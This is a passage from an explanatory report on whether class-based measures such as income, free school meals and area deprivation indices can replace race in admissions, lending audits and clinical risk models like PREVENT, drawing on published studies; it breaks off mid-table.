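
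### What poor applicants gain

A class-based rule that does little for racial equality may still help the poor a great deal. Of the lender's 137 extra approvals, about 86 go to poor people outside the protected group, whom a racial correction would ignore. By Fishkin's argument, the racial correction might also miss the group's poor members, since all 30 extra approvals could go to the 70 better-off members whom the lender had refused.

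At Payton, the bonus for low family income raised the share of low-income students from 15 to 43 percent, much more than a racial bonus with the same average score could. Reardon and colleagues also conclude that class preferences bring in poorer students in a way that racial preferences do not. The difference is smaller in their sensitivity test, which ran 100 simulations with varied assumptions. Its estimates imply that the strongest class preference raises the share of students from the poorer two fifths of families by about 28 percentage points, and the racial preference by about 22.

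Some colleges have greatly increased the share of their students who receive Pell Grants. At the University of Virginia, the share rose from 14 to 24 percent in the five years to 2024, according to Kahlenberg and Shannon. Pell Grants are a loose measure of poverty, though, since a family of four could qualify in 2024–25 with an income of up to about $76,000.

Poor students also need money to attend once a college admits them. Reardon and colleagues assume that cost never stops an admitted student from enrolling, and warn that their results may overstate what class preferences can do without more financial aid. Lenders face a different problem, because a loan helps a poor applicant only if the applicant can repay it.

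### Racial quotas inside class quotas in Brazil

Brazil combines class and race in one rule. Under its Quota Law of 2012, federal universities reserve half their places for applicants who attended public high schools, which mostly serve families who can't afford private ones. Half of those reserved places are for applicants from low-income households, defined since 2023 as those with an income of no more than one minimum wage per person. Within each half of the reserved places, universities set aside places for Black, brown and Indigenous applicants in proportion to their share of the state's population.

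A course with 100 places would reserve 50 for public-school applicants. In a state where Black, brown and Indigenous people make up 60 percent of the population, at least 30 of those 50 would go to applicants from these groups, including 15 from low-income households. Wealthy families who use private schools cannot benefit from the racial quota, and poor white applicants cannot take most of the class quota. A Black applicant from a private school has to compete for the open places, so the law does not help the kind of middle-class applicant Wilson was worried about if the family paid for private schooling.

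The lender could use the same idea. Suppose it makes 80 extra approvals, all to poor applicants, and reserves half for the protected group. It then approves 110 of the group's 200 members and 440 of the other 800 applicants, which is 55 percent of each. This closes the gap with 57 fewer approvals than the rule based on poverty alone, but the lender has to know each applicant's race and act on it.

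## Income or neighbourhood: which measures disadvantage better?

The lender in the example knew which of its 1,000 applicants were poor. A real lender or university has to find out, either by asking about household income or by using the applicant's address. The address is easier to get because nearly every application form already includes it. But when Chicago's selective schools relied on addresses, they missed many poor students whom a bonus for low family income would have reached.

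### Poor people outside poor areas

The English Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD) ranks areas of about 650 households by income, employment, health, education, crime, housing and living environment. Some universities use it in contextual admissions, where they lower the grades they require from applicants who have had fewer advantages. *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access* (Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui, 2022) compares the index with eligibility for free school meals, which the state provides to children in families on certain low-income benefits. The study uses records on 1.14 million pupils aged 15 or 16, of whom 23.2 percent had been eligible for free meals at some point in the previous six years.

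Only 45 percent of these free-meal pupils lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, and about half of the pupils who lived there had never had free meals. Out of 1,000 pupils, roughly 200 live in the most deprived fifth, of whom only about 100 are poor by this test, while another 130 poor pupils live elsewhere. Concluding that a particular pupil is poor because her area is deprived is an example of the ecological fallacy. The index may describe the area well, and a pupil from the most deprived fifth is still about twice as likely as the average pupil to have had free meals, but the conclusion about her will be wrong about half the time.

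If a university counts more areas as deprived, it includes more pupils who are not poor. ACORN, in the table below, is a commercial classification of postcodes that each cover about 15 households. POLAR ranks much larger areas by the share of their young people who enter higher education.

| Areas counted as deprived | Free-meal pupils missed | Pupils included who never had free meals |
|---|---|---|
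| Most deprived fifth on the IMD | 55% | 50% |
| Most deprived two fifths on the IMD | 30% | 60% |
| ACORN's two poorest categories | 28% | 57% |
| Lowest fifth on POLAR | 70% | 60% |
| Lowest two fifths on POLAR | 50% | 67% |

Some pupils who never had free meals may still be poor, because some families do not claim them and others earn just above the income limit. Campbell and Obolenskaya (2021), in *No such thing as a free lunch?*, also found signs that free-meal records increasingly miss young children from low-income families.

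Boliver and colleagues think it is worse for a scheme to include better-off applicants than to miss poor ones. A scheme that misses some poor applicants still helps those it finds, but one that fills up with better-off applicants wastes its places. They warn that such a scheme could even make a university less open, if it brought in more better-off students for each poor one than the university already had. This seems unlikely at a selective university, since even POLAR's lowest fifth contains two free-meal pupils for every three others. But the risk is greater than that ratio suggests, because successful applicants are not typical of their areas, as Ellison and Pathak found in Chicago.

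American area measures match individuals no better. *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* used data on about 3.47 million people and found a correlation of only 0.23 between having a high household income and living in a census tract with a high median income, and 0.16 for counties. If half of the people had high incomes and half lived in high-income tracts, the tract correlation would mean that about 62 percent of high-income people lived in high-income tracts, compared with 38 percent of everyone else.

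Area measures can help predict health even when they correlate weakly with residents' individual circumstances. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, studied 2.8 million American patients and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.33 between area measures and patients' own education, poverty and occupation. The area measures were generally better at predicting high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease, while patients' own education and poverty were better at predicting death. One possible reason for the area measures' advantage is that surroundings affect health whatever a resident earns. A health service dividing money between districts can reasonably use an area average. An area average is less suitable for a university choosing between two applicants. According to its official guidance, the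 IMD is "not a suitable tool for targeting individuals".

### Errors in income data

Income is a better guide than neighbourhood to a person's circumstances, but a single year's income can also be misleading. Jerrim (2021), in *Measuring Disadvantage*, used a long-running study of 7,439 children in England whose parents reported their income six times between the child's first year and age 14. He treated the fifth of children with the lowest long-run family incomes as poor. He then tested how well simpler measures identified these children, setting each measure's cut-off to minimise errors. The table applies his error rates to 1,000 children, 200 of whom are poor.

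| Measure | Poor children identified | Other children wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Household income at age 14 | 172 | 168 |
| Share of school time on free meals | 148 | 160 |
| Index combining free meals and area data | 158 | 256 |
| ACORN | 152 | 248 |
| IMD | 146 | 240 |
| POLAR | 122 | 384 |

Jerrim's brief describes some of its false-positive rates as shares of the children a measure picks out. Those rates are consistent with his cut-offs only if they are shares of all children who are not poor, so the table presents them that way.

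A single year's income wrongly includes nearly as many children as it correctly identifies, because its best cut-off covers the poorest third of families rather than the poorest fifth. The IMD identifies about as many poor children as free-meal records do, but wrongly includes 50% more children than those records. Adding area data to free-meal records helps little, because the combined index identifies only ten more poor children than free-meal records alone and wrongly includes 96 more who are not poor.

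Area measures are also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among children whose areas have the same IMD score, those from ethnic minorities are more likely to be poor. Jerrim found the same for children in London, in rented homes, with single parents or with young mothers. A British university that corrected by area would therefore tend to overlook poor applicants from ethnic minorities, who are often the people it most wants to reach. Free-meal records have less of this bias, particularly for renters and single-parent families.

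### Getting the data and checking it

Universities have often used POLAR, the worst of these measures, because it was the one available to them. In 2017, 16 of the 25 selective British universities with available data used POLAR in admissions, and only four used household income. England's higher education regulator had also used POLAR to set its targets for wider access, which gave universities a reason to recruit by it. In August 2021 the national admissions service began telling universities which applicants had received free school meals. The Sutton Trust, the charity that published Jerrim's brief, recommends free school meals as the first choice, then ACORN, then the IMD. It advises never using POLAR to judge an individual student.

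Income is less stable than an address. Jerrim found a correlation of 0.81 between one year's income and long-run income, which is high, but a single year can still be unusually good or bad. Eligibility for free school meals varies even more. In Boliver and colleagues' data, 11.3 percent of pupils were eligible in their final year before the exams at 16, about half the number eligible at some time in the previous six years, so a university that checked only that final year would miss the other half. Averaging over several years solves much of this problem but requires records for those years.

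Applicants can misreport their family's income, and self-employed parents' earnings are hard to establish even without dishonesty. Tax records help, and Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college, has accepted official tax summaries from applicants to its foundation year. Parental education is harder to check because no document proves that a parent lacks a degree, and about two thirds of recent English graduates were the first in their family to get one. An address is easy to verify, and Limburg and colleagues count resistance to error and fraud among the advantages of area measures. But a well-off family in a deprived area can benefit without fraud, and one living just outside can rent a flat inside it.

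Using an address also appears to be better for privacy. Jerrim prefers free-meal histories to a national database of household incomes partly because incomes are sensitive. Giving a postcode feels less intrusive, although it can reveal a good deal about the applicant's likely race and national origin.

### How the Area Deprivation Index is built

The best-known American index is the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which Gopal Singh published in 2003. He took 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing, and used factor analysis, a method that looks for measures which rise and fall together, to give each a weight. An area's raw score is the weighted sum

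w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₁₇·x₁₇

where each x is one census measure and w is its weight. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* describes the remaining steps. The researchers rescale the scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, then rank areas by percentile, with 100 the most deprived. The areas are census block groups of 600 to 3,000 people. The University of Wisconsin publishes the rankings in its Neighborhood Atlas.

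The 17 measures come in different units. A poverty rate lies between 0 and 1, while a median home value may be several hundred thousand dollars. Researchers normally standardise such measures by subtracting the national average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. Singh's weights are meant for standardised measures, but the Neighborhood Atlas left out this step. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, calculated the effect of this omission. Three of the 17 measures, each at its 85th percentile of deprivation, show the problem.

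| Measure | Weight | Value | Contribution to raw score | Standardised value | Contribution if standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 0.0977 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Median household income | −0.0977 | $36,854 | −3,601 | −0.88 | 0.09 |
| Median home value | −0.0688 | $96,800 | −6,660 | −0.72 | 0.05 |

Income and home value make up 98.8 percent of the unstandardised score, and home value alone makes up 64 percent. Petterson then rebuilt the index from these two measures, dropping the other 15. About 93 percent of block groups kept the same percentile, and all but one of the others moved by a single point. A standardised version had a correlation of only 0.72 with the published rankings. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* correctly describes poverty, income and education as the most heavily weighted items, but the weights do not show how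 much each item affects the unstandardised score.

Expensive cities look prosperous as a result. Nearly all of Washington, DC falls in the three least deprived tenths of the country. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* reports that Edward Hannan and colleagues found the same pattern in and around New York City, where areas with high poverty, high unemployment and little schooling had very low deprivation scores because homes there were so expensive. Most residents of such areas may not own a home. In areas where fewer than about 23 percent of households own their home, Petterson found an average poverty rate of 21 percent and an average home value of about $350,000, well above the national figure. The survey estimates of those home values were also imprecise, with an average margin of error of about $105,000.

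The rankings affect public spending because Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays some groups of doctors and hospitals more to treat patients from deprived areas. One of its schemes counts an area as deprived if it ranks at or above the 85th percentile. No block group in Washington reaches that level, and hardly any in New York City do.

In defence of the index, *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, from Wisconsin's Center for Health Disparities Research, reports that nearly 1,500 peer-reviewed publications link it to health outcomes. Those publications show that the index predicts health, but not that it measures deprivation on 17 dimensions. If the score is mostly home values and income, the studies mostly show that people are sicker where homes are cheap and incomes are low. In July 2023 the Neighborhood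 Atlas issued a new version that adjusts for small survey samples, and described the effect on rankings as slight. But Petterson found that about a fifth of block groups had moved by ten percentile points or more, and that home values still dominated the score. The revision could therefore change whether a family counts as living in a deprived area, even if its address and income stayed the same.

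### The Balanced Area Deprivation Index

Morid, Tillman and Halperin (2025), in *Balanced Area Deprivation Index (bADI)*, kept the same 17 measures, standardised them and calculated new weights. All three work at Optum AI Labs, part of the health company UnitedHealth Group. In the median county, the correlation between the index and home values fell from 0.90 to 0.58. Across the New York metropolitan area it fell from 0.63 to 0.27, but around San Jose it stayed at 0.62. The new weights probably contributed little to the drops, because Petterson had found that weights from 1990 and 2020 data give almost the same rankings once the measures are standardised.

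The balanced index also correlates more strongly than the original with most health measures. Its correlation with counties' life expectancy is 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the original, and its correlation with diabetes is 0.80, compared with 0.59. The original has the stronger correlation with heart disease, at 0.88 compared with 0.79. Limburg and colleagues provide separate evidence for standardising. In small towns and rural areas, the Wisconsin version did not predict high blood pressure, while a standardised version predicted it better than any other area measure.

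Morid and colleagues' results on cost are harder to use. They examined claims from a million Medicare patients and adjusted for severity of illness. In traditional Medicare, patients in the most deprived fifth of areas on the balanced index cost less than those in the middle fifth, although Morid and colleagues write in their discussion section that spending rises with deprivation. Lower spending may reflect unmet need, as it did in the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. One Medicare scheme raises its spending target by $30 for a patient from the most deprived tenth of areas and cuts it by $6 for one from the less deprived half. Morid and colleagues point out that the original ADI classes the South Bronx, one of the poorest districts in the country, as advantaged. *The development of the Community Deprivation Index* (Robst, Cogburn and colleagues, 2024) also revises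 the ADI with these payments in mind.

Standardising corrects the ranking of areas, but a poor household and a better-off one next door still receive the same score.

### Redlining and its reverse

Lenders were excluding people by neighbourhood long before anyone proposed using neighbourhoods to help them. Redlining meant refusing mortgages, insurance and other services in particular neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. Congress outlawed it in housing in 1968, but many American postcodes still correlate with race. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes two more recent cases. ProPublica found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than drivers of equal risk in mostly white ones. Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighbourhoods, and that income differences did not fully explain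 the pattern.

The overlap between neighbourhood and race can also make a neighbourhood correction more useful, because the correction may reach Black applicants in poor areas whom an income test would miss.

A lender whose model takes postcodes as an input can penalise people in deprived areas through their scores while favouring them with a higher risk limit. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20 percent, and its model adds six percentage points to the risk of people in deprived areas. The bank then raises the limit for those areas to 24 percent and advertises the change as help for poor neighbourhoods. An applicant there whose other features suggest a risk of 15 percent scores 21 and gets a loan. Another, whose other features suggest 19 percent, scores 25 and is refused, although the bank would have approved her if she lived outside a deprived area.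 The higher limit offsets only four of the six added points, and nobody can see that from the cut-offs alone.

Saxena and colleagues propose treating location as a protected characteristic alongside race, at least where there is a history of discrimination by place. Two otherwise similar applicants should then get similar decisions wherever they live. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid both redlining and a bonus for applicants from deprived postcodes.

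Results also depend on where officials draw the boundaries, a difficulty geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Take four blocks of equal population with poverty rates of 50, 40, 20 and 10 percent. If an official joins the poorest block to the richest and the middle two to each other, both areas have a rate of 30 percent and neither stands out. If the official joins the two poorest blocks instead, one area has a rate of 45 percent and the other 15. Saxena and colleagues recommend testing a model with several sets of boundaries. They also complain that researchers who even out results between places seldom check whether racial gaps shrink.

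### Race inferred from an address

That check requires data on race, which many lenders do not have. Auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Relman Colfax did for Upstart. The usual formula is

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(race | surname) · Pr(area | race)

where the auditor rescales the results so that they add up to one across all races. Suppose 40 percent of people with a given surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that an area is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans but only one in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so someone with that surname in that area has a two-thirds chance of being Black. The federal consumer finance regulator relied on this method in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a car lender.

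Neighbourhood is a difficult proxy for race because it also predicts income, which affects who gets a loan. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and the poor one has the reverse. If a lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, the approval rates are 70 percent for group a and 30 percent for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person the more likely race for their neighbourhood will count everyone in the rich one as group a and everyone in the poor one as group b, and report a gap of 100 points.

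The auditor could instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. This gives the right answer here, but only because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. The table adds two lenders that each favour one group. They approve 80 percent of the favoured group and 70 percent of the other in the rich neighbourhood, and 30 and 20 percent respectively in the poor one.

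| Lender | True gap | Gap with one race per person | Gap with fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours group a | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Favours group b | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Chen and colleagues devised the lender that treats neighbours alike and the one that favours group b. The remaining figures come from the same arithmetic. With fractional counting, a lender that discriminates against group b looks almost the same as one that favours it.

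They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from the census tract alone. Giving each applicant one race overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while fractional counting understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in segregated tracts were approved less often than those living elsewhere. Relman Colfax counted Upstart's applicants fractionally, so it may also have understated the gap, although using surnames would have made its guesses more accurate than using the tract alone.

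Many auditors use regression instead, which compares prices between races while holding other features constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and matched each to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. They also inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and postcode. About 86 percent of the people this method labelled white were white, but it also labelled 32 percent of Black voters as white.

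Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did, measured by reported race. Xin and colleagues calculated that mislabelling alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, because it mixes the groups. But the gap by inferred race was $3.42, which is 29 percent too large, probably because the people whom the method labels Black live disproportionately in heavily Black postcodes, where premiums are higher. The gap by inferred race was still too large after adjusting for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 by reported race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred labels made the raw gaps too small. These premiums vary only with postcode, age and sex, so the error could be smaller for prices that also depend on a driver's own record.

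Such errors matter most when an auditor tests a neighbourhood-based correction. Suppose the lender that approved only applicants from the rich neighbourhood starts making 20 loans in the poor one. If those loans go to both groups in proportion, the true gap falls from 40 points to 32, and fractional counting gives the right figure. If all 20 go to members of group a, the true gap widens to 60 points, but an auditor who counts fractionally will still report 32. This case is extreme, but the UCLA figures suggest that a bonus for deprived areas could easily favour one group in the same way. An audit of a neighbourhood correction therefore needs applicants' self-reported race. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold those records and run the tests, so that the insurer never learns any customer's race.

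## What happened when prediction models replaced race with class measures

Medicine offers the most direct evidence on the effects of removing race from a model, with or without replacing it with a class measure. Hospitals usually record patients' race, so researchers do not have to infer it from an address, as a lender's auditor often does. Researchers also learn what happened to patients whom a model scored as low-risk, whereas a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

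### Why medical bodies removed race

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients, because Black people in the studies behind it had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. Where the formula would have given other patients an estimate of 18, it gave Black patients 21, so they could not start building up waiting time until their disease got worse. In 2021 researchers published a replacement that omits race.

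Were, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, support such changes on the general ground that racial categories do not match discrete genetic groups, so developers should not assume that racial differences in outcomes are biological. A related argument is that race affects health through social conditions such as poverty, work and housing. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, report that this argument motivated removing race from the main American heart-risk equations. If it is right, a good enough measure of those conditions should make race unnecessary.

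Were and colleagues also warn that simply discarding race can do harm. The effect depends largely on whether race had made patients look sicker or healthier. Including race in the kidney formula made Black patients look healthier, so removing it brought them care sooner. Removing it from the old heart formula makes doctors less likely to offer Black patients treatment, because including race often made them look sicker.

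### The PREVENT equations

The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, using separate equations for Black and white patients. Doctors generally considered a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when the risk reached 7.5 percent. The equations overestimated most people's risk. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement called PREVENT, built on records of more than three million adults. It leaves out race and adds kidney function. Doctors can also enter two laboratory results and a social deprivation index for the patient's postcode, which covers poverty, education, employment, home ownership, overcrowding, family type and access to a car.

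In March 2026 the main American guideline on cholesterol adopted PREVENT and lowered the risk cut-off for recommending statins to 5 percent. PREVENT uses deprivation as a predictor, not as the basis of a correction, so deprivation can raise or lower a patient's estimated risk, but the cut-off is the same for everyone.

In Britain, by contrast, the QRISK calculator included area deprivation in 2007 and added patients' self-identified ethnicity a year later, according to Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*. The current version, QRISK3, still uses both.

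### Whose risk PREVENT gets wrong

The clearest failure is among young adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) used records on 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 in the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California. Over ten years, 1.4 percent of Black members developed cardiovascular disease (here heart attack, stroke or heart failure), compared with 0.6 to 0.7 percent in other groups. PREVENT predicted only 54 percent of Black members' actual risk, but 96 to 107 percent of the actual risk in the other groups. Adding the deprivation index did not improve PREVENT's accuracy or fairness.

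Some arithmetic suggests why. A model that ignores race gives everyone with the same features x a blend of the groups' risks:

R(x) = q(x) · r₁(x) + (1 − q(x)) · r₀(x)

r₁ is the actual risk of Black people with those features, r₀ is that of everyone else, and q is the share of people with those features who are Black. About 9 percent of the people in PREVENT's development data were Black. If the medical features explained none of the racial difference among young adults, and the risks were 1.4 percent for Black adults and 0.7 percent for others, the model would predict a risk of 0.76 percent for everyone, which is 54 percent of Black adults' actual risk. This matches Gauen and colleagues' figure exactly only by coincidence, because PREVENT's data came mostly from older people, but the mechanism is probably much the same.

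A deprivation index helps by separating areas where q is high from areas where it is low. If Black people made up 30 percent of the residents of deprived areas, the blended risk there would rise to 0.91 percent. That is still only 65 percent of Black residents' risk, and it overstates their neighbours' risk. At Kaiser, an area's deprivation was also a poor guide to who was at risk, because Hispanic members also tended to live in deprived areas but did not have the extra risk that Black members had.

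These results do not show how many young Black adults missed treatment. Doubling a predicted risk of less than 1 percent would leave most people far below the 5 percent cut-off. However, the 2026 guideline also considers 30-year risk for people under 60, and Gauen and colleagues tested only ten-year predictions. They also excluded about three quarters of members in their twenties and thirties who had no history of heart disease, mostly because measurements were missing or out of range. Young people who have had a cholesterol test may differ from those who have not.

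Among adults of all ages, the pattern is less clear. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) followed 361,778 patients aged 30 to 79 at Sutter Health in Northern California. They sorted each group into tenths by predicted risk and measured how steeply actual risk rose with predicted risk. The model tends to underestimate risk if the slope is above 1 and overestimate it if the slope is below 1.

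| Group | Slope for all cardiovascular disease | Slope for heart attack and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| White | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For all cardiovascular disease, PREVENT underestimated white patients' risk about as much as Black patients'. The larger difference was between those two groups and Asian patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) also generally found overestimates for Asian adults and underestimates for white adults. Yan and colleagues used the version without the deprivation index, but adding the index seems unlikely to solve this problem. At Kaiser, Asian and white members both tended to live in less deprived areas. If that is also true at Sutter, the index would lower both groups' scores, and white patients' scores are already too low.

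The category "Asian" also combines groups for which the predictions differed in accuracy. The slope for all cardiovascular disease was 0.99 for Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients, so a single correction for all Asian patients would make the accurate predictions for Indian patients less accurate.

Two other evaluations found fewer problems. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, 2026) found that PREVENT slightly underestimated risk in Duke University's patient records but performed consistently across subgroups. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested the full version, which includes the deprivation index, on 6,098 people aged 45 to 84 in MESA, a long-running study. Among Black participants, each risk category had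 between 94 and 111 percent of the predicted number of heart attacks and strokes.

This is good evidence that the race-free model can work for older Black adults, although it may be too favourable. The data used to build PREVENT included MESA participants' records. Many participants also began taking statins during the study, which would have prevented some heart attacks and made low predictions look more accurate. An earlier analysis of MESA, which Wright and colleagues cite, concluded that PREVENT underestimated risk for white, Black and Hispanic participants.

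There is less evidence on accuracy by class. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 554,675 adults from several American health systems. Among people whose predicted risk was at the 25th percentile, 1.5 percent of those with public insurance had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7 percent of those with private insurance. At the 95th percentile, 14.2 percent of graduates had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 10.7 percent of non-graduates. The first result suggests that PREVENT misses some of the risk that comes with poverty, but the second is evidence against this. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model with and without social predictors, accuracy hardly differed.

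### Who qualifies for statins

Several studies estimated how many people would gain or lose a statin recommendation under PREVENT. The table gives the percentage change in the number of people who qualify, compared with the old formula and its rules.

| Patients and new rule | Everyone | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt clinics, cut-off still at 7.5% | −78% | −81% | – |
| Vanderbilt clinics, cut-off lowered to 3% | +28% | −5% | +33% |
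| MESA, cut-off lowered to 5% | −9% | −15% | – |
| National survey, full 2026 guideline | +36% | +23% | +42% |

Wright and colleagues produced the Vanderbilt figures from the records of 36,430 primary-care patients in Tennessee who were not taking statins. The national figures come from *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026), which used a survey of 2,747 adults. The totals change in opposite directions because PREVENT gives lower risks but the new guideline lowers the cut-off. The guideline also recommends statins for some people regardless of their predicted risk, including many with kidney disease. In every row, Black patients lose more or gain less than patients as a whole.

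The racial make-up that Spitz and colleagues report for each group of patients implies that, nationally, about 58 percent of Black adults and 55 percent of white adults now qualify, compared with roughly 47 and 39 percent before. These estimates are imprecise because only 80 people in the survey lost eligibility. The survey did not include the deprivation index, so it shows the effect of removing race without adding a class measure. People who newly qualified had about the same family income, relative to the poverty line, as the whole sample.

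In the Vanderbilt study, the index was available for nearly every patient, and it lowered risk scores only among patients who were not Black. It therefore reduced the racial disparity in lost statin eligibility by making fewer other patients eligible, without making more Black patients eligible. Even with the index, the difference between Black and white patients' average predicted risk shrank from 1.0 percentage point to 0.2.

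Wright and colleagues had no records of later heart attacks, so they could not test which formula was more accurate. Data from MESA suggest that many of the old recommendations were based on overestimated risks. Black participants made up 27 percent of that sample but accounted for about 58 percent of the net loss of recommendations. Yet the new predictions for them were fairly accurate, and among all participants who lost a recommendation, 4.9 percent had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, just below the new 5 percent cut-off.

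Most of the drop in MESA came from PREVENT's optional inputs, which are the deprivation index and two laboratory results. Without them, recommendations would have fallen by 1.2 percentage points instead of 4.8. Murphy and colleagues added all three at once, so the effect of the index alone is unknown.

If the old model overestimated Black patients' risk, a new model can be accurate on average and still reduce their treatment. Someone who thinks treatment should be based on risk should accept that result. But Wright and colleagues point out that eligible Black patients are already less likely than eligible white patients to take statins, which makes underestimating their risk more worrying than overestimating it.

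### Personal circumstances instead of postcodes

The deprivation index may fail because it describes areas rather than individuals. Downie and colleagues tested personal measures on 1,998 Black and white adults in Baltimore. An earlier study had recruited these adults from above and below the poverty line in both racial groups. The researchers did not have the postcodes needed for the index. After adjusting for PREVENT's prediction, they found that poverty, education and home ownership were no longer significantly associated with death from cardiovascular disease. However, unemployed people died of it at more than three times the rate of employed people with the same predicted risk.

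About half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health. The apparently strong effect of class may therefore reflect existing illness that was not captured in PREVENT's inputs. Only 55 participants died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, which is too few to separate the two explanations or to rule out modest effects of poverty.

Adding unemployment raised the model's concordance from 0.76 to 0.79, a change small enough to be due to chance. Concordance is the probability that a model gives a higher score to someone who goes on to have the event than to someone who does not. It measures ranking, so it cannot show that every score in a group is too low. Halving the predicted risk of every Black patient, for example, would not change the ranking among Black patients. At Kaiser, concordance was similar in all racial groups even though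 PREVENT underestimated Black members' risk by nearly half.

Concordance is the main measure in much of this research. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* (Xia, An and colleagues, 2024) combined four American studies with 26,316 participants. Low education, low income and unemployment were each associated with more heart attacks and strokes, whether measured for the person or the area. Adding only the area measures to the old formula did not improve its concordance. According to Downie and colleagues, adding personal measures as well brought modest improvements among Black participants, and personal measures also made PREVENT slightly more accurate when it already included the deprivation index. These improvements suggest that a person's own circumstances provide information that is not in the index.

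Ghosh and colleagues, in a study that Downie and colleagues summarise, came closer to directly swapping race for class. They rebuilt the old formula without race, using data from a large group of Black and white Americans, and found it about as accurate as the version with race. Blood pressure, diabetes and smoking had apparently captured most of what race had contributed, and adding social measures to the race-free version made no difference. The result supports leaving race out of this formula for that population, but not replacing it with class.

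*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) describes a model that keeps race as a predictor. Over three years, 35.9 percent of Black patients and 20.7 percent of white patients had a cardiovascular event. Leaving race out would have lowered a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about three percentage points. This is much less than the 15-point gap between the groups, so the other predictors must account for most of that gap. The paper rejects postcode deprivation as a replacement for race because an area average may not describe the patient.

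### Models with and without race

Research on cancer shows more clearly what race can add. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues used records on 4,230 patients in a large Southern California health system to build several models that predict whether the cancer will return. A high score would justify closer monitoring, so the most harmful error is to classify a patient as low-risk when their cancer will return.

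The model without race missed 12.0 percent of Hispanic patients whose cancer returned, but only 3.1 percent of white ones. With race as a predictor, the rates were 9.2 and 7.9 percent. This nearly closed the gap, but the increase for white patients contributed more than the decrease for Hispanic patients. Few patients had a recurrence, so all four rates are uncertain. Khor and colleagues also tried a separate model for each group, but this did not make the results fairer, probably because some groups were too small.

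The study shows that omitting race can make errors less equal, and that adding it back can redistribute errors without removing many. None of these models replaced race with a class measure, so the study cannot show whether income or deprivation would have worked as well as race.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, give a specific reason why race might be useful. A family history of cancer helps predict a person's own risk, but these histories are less reliable for Black patients, whose relatives may have had less access to diagnosis. As an invented example, suppose there are equally large groups of Black and white patients, and 30 percent of each group have a parent who had cancer. Those patients have a 6 percent risk of cancer themselves, and everyone else has a 2 percent risk. The white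 patients' records are complete, but half of the Black patients with an affected parent have no record of it.

| Patients with no recorded family history | Actual risk | Predicted without race | Predicted with race |
|---|---|---|---|
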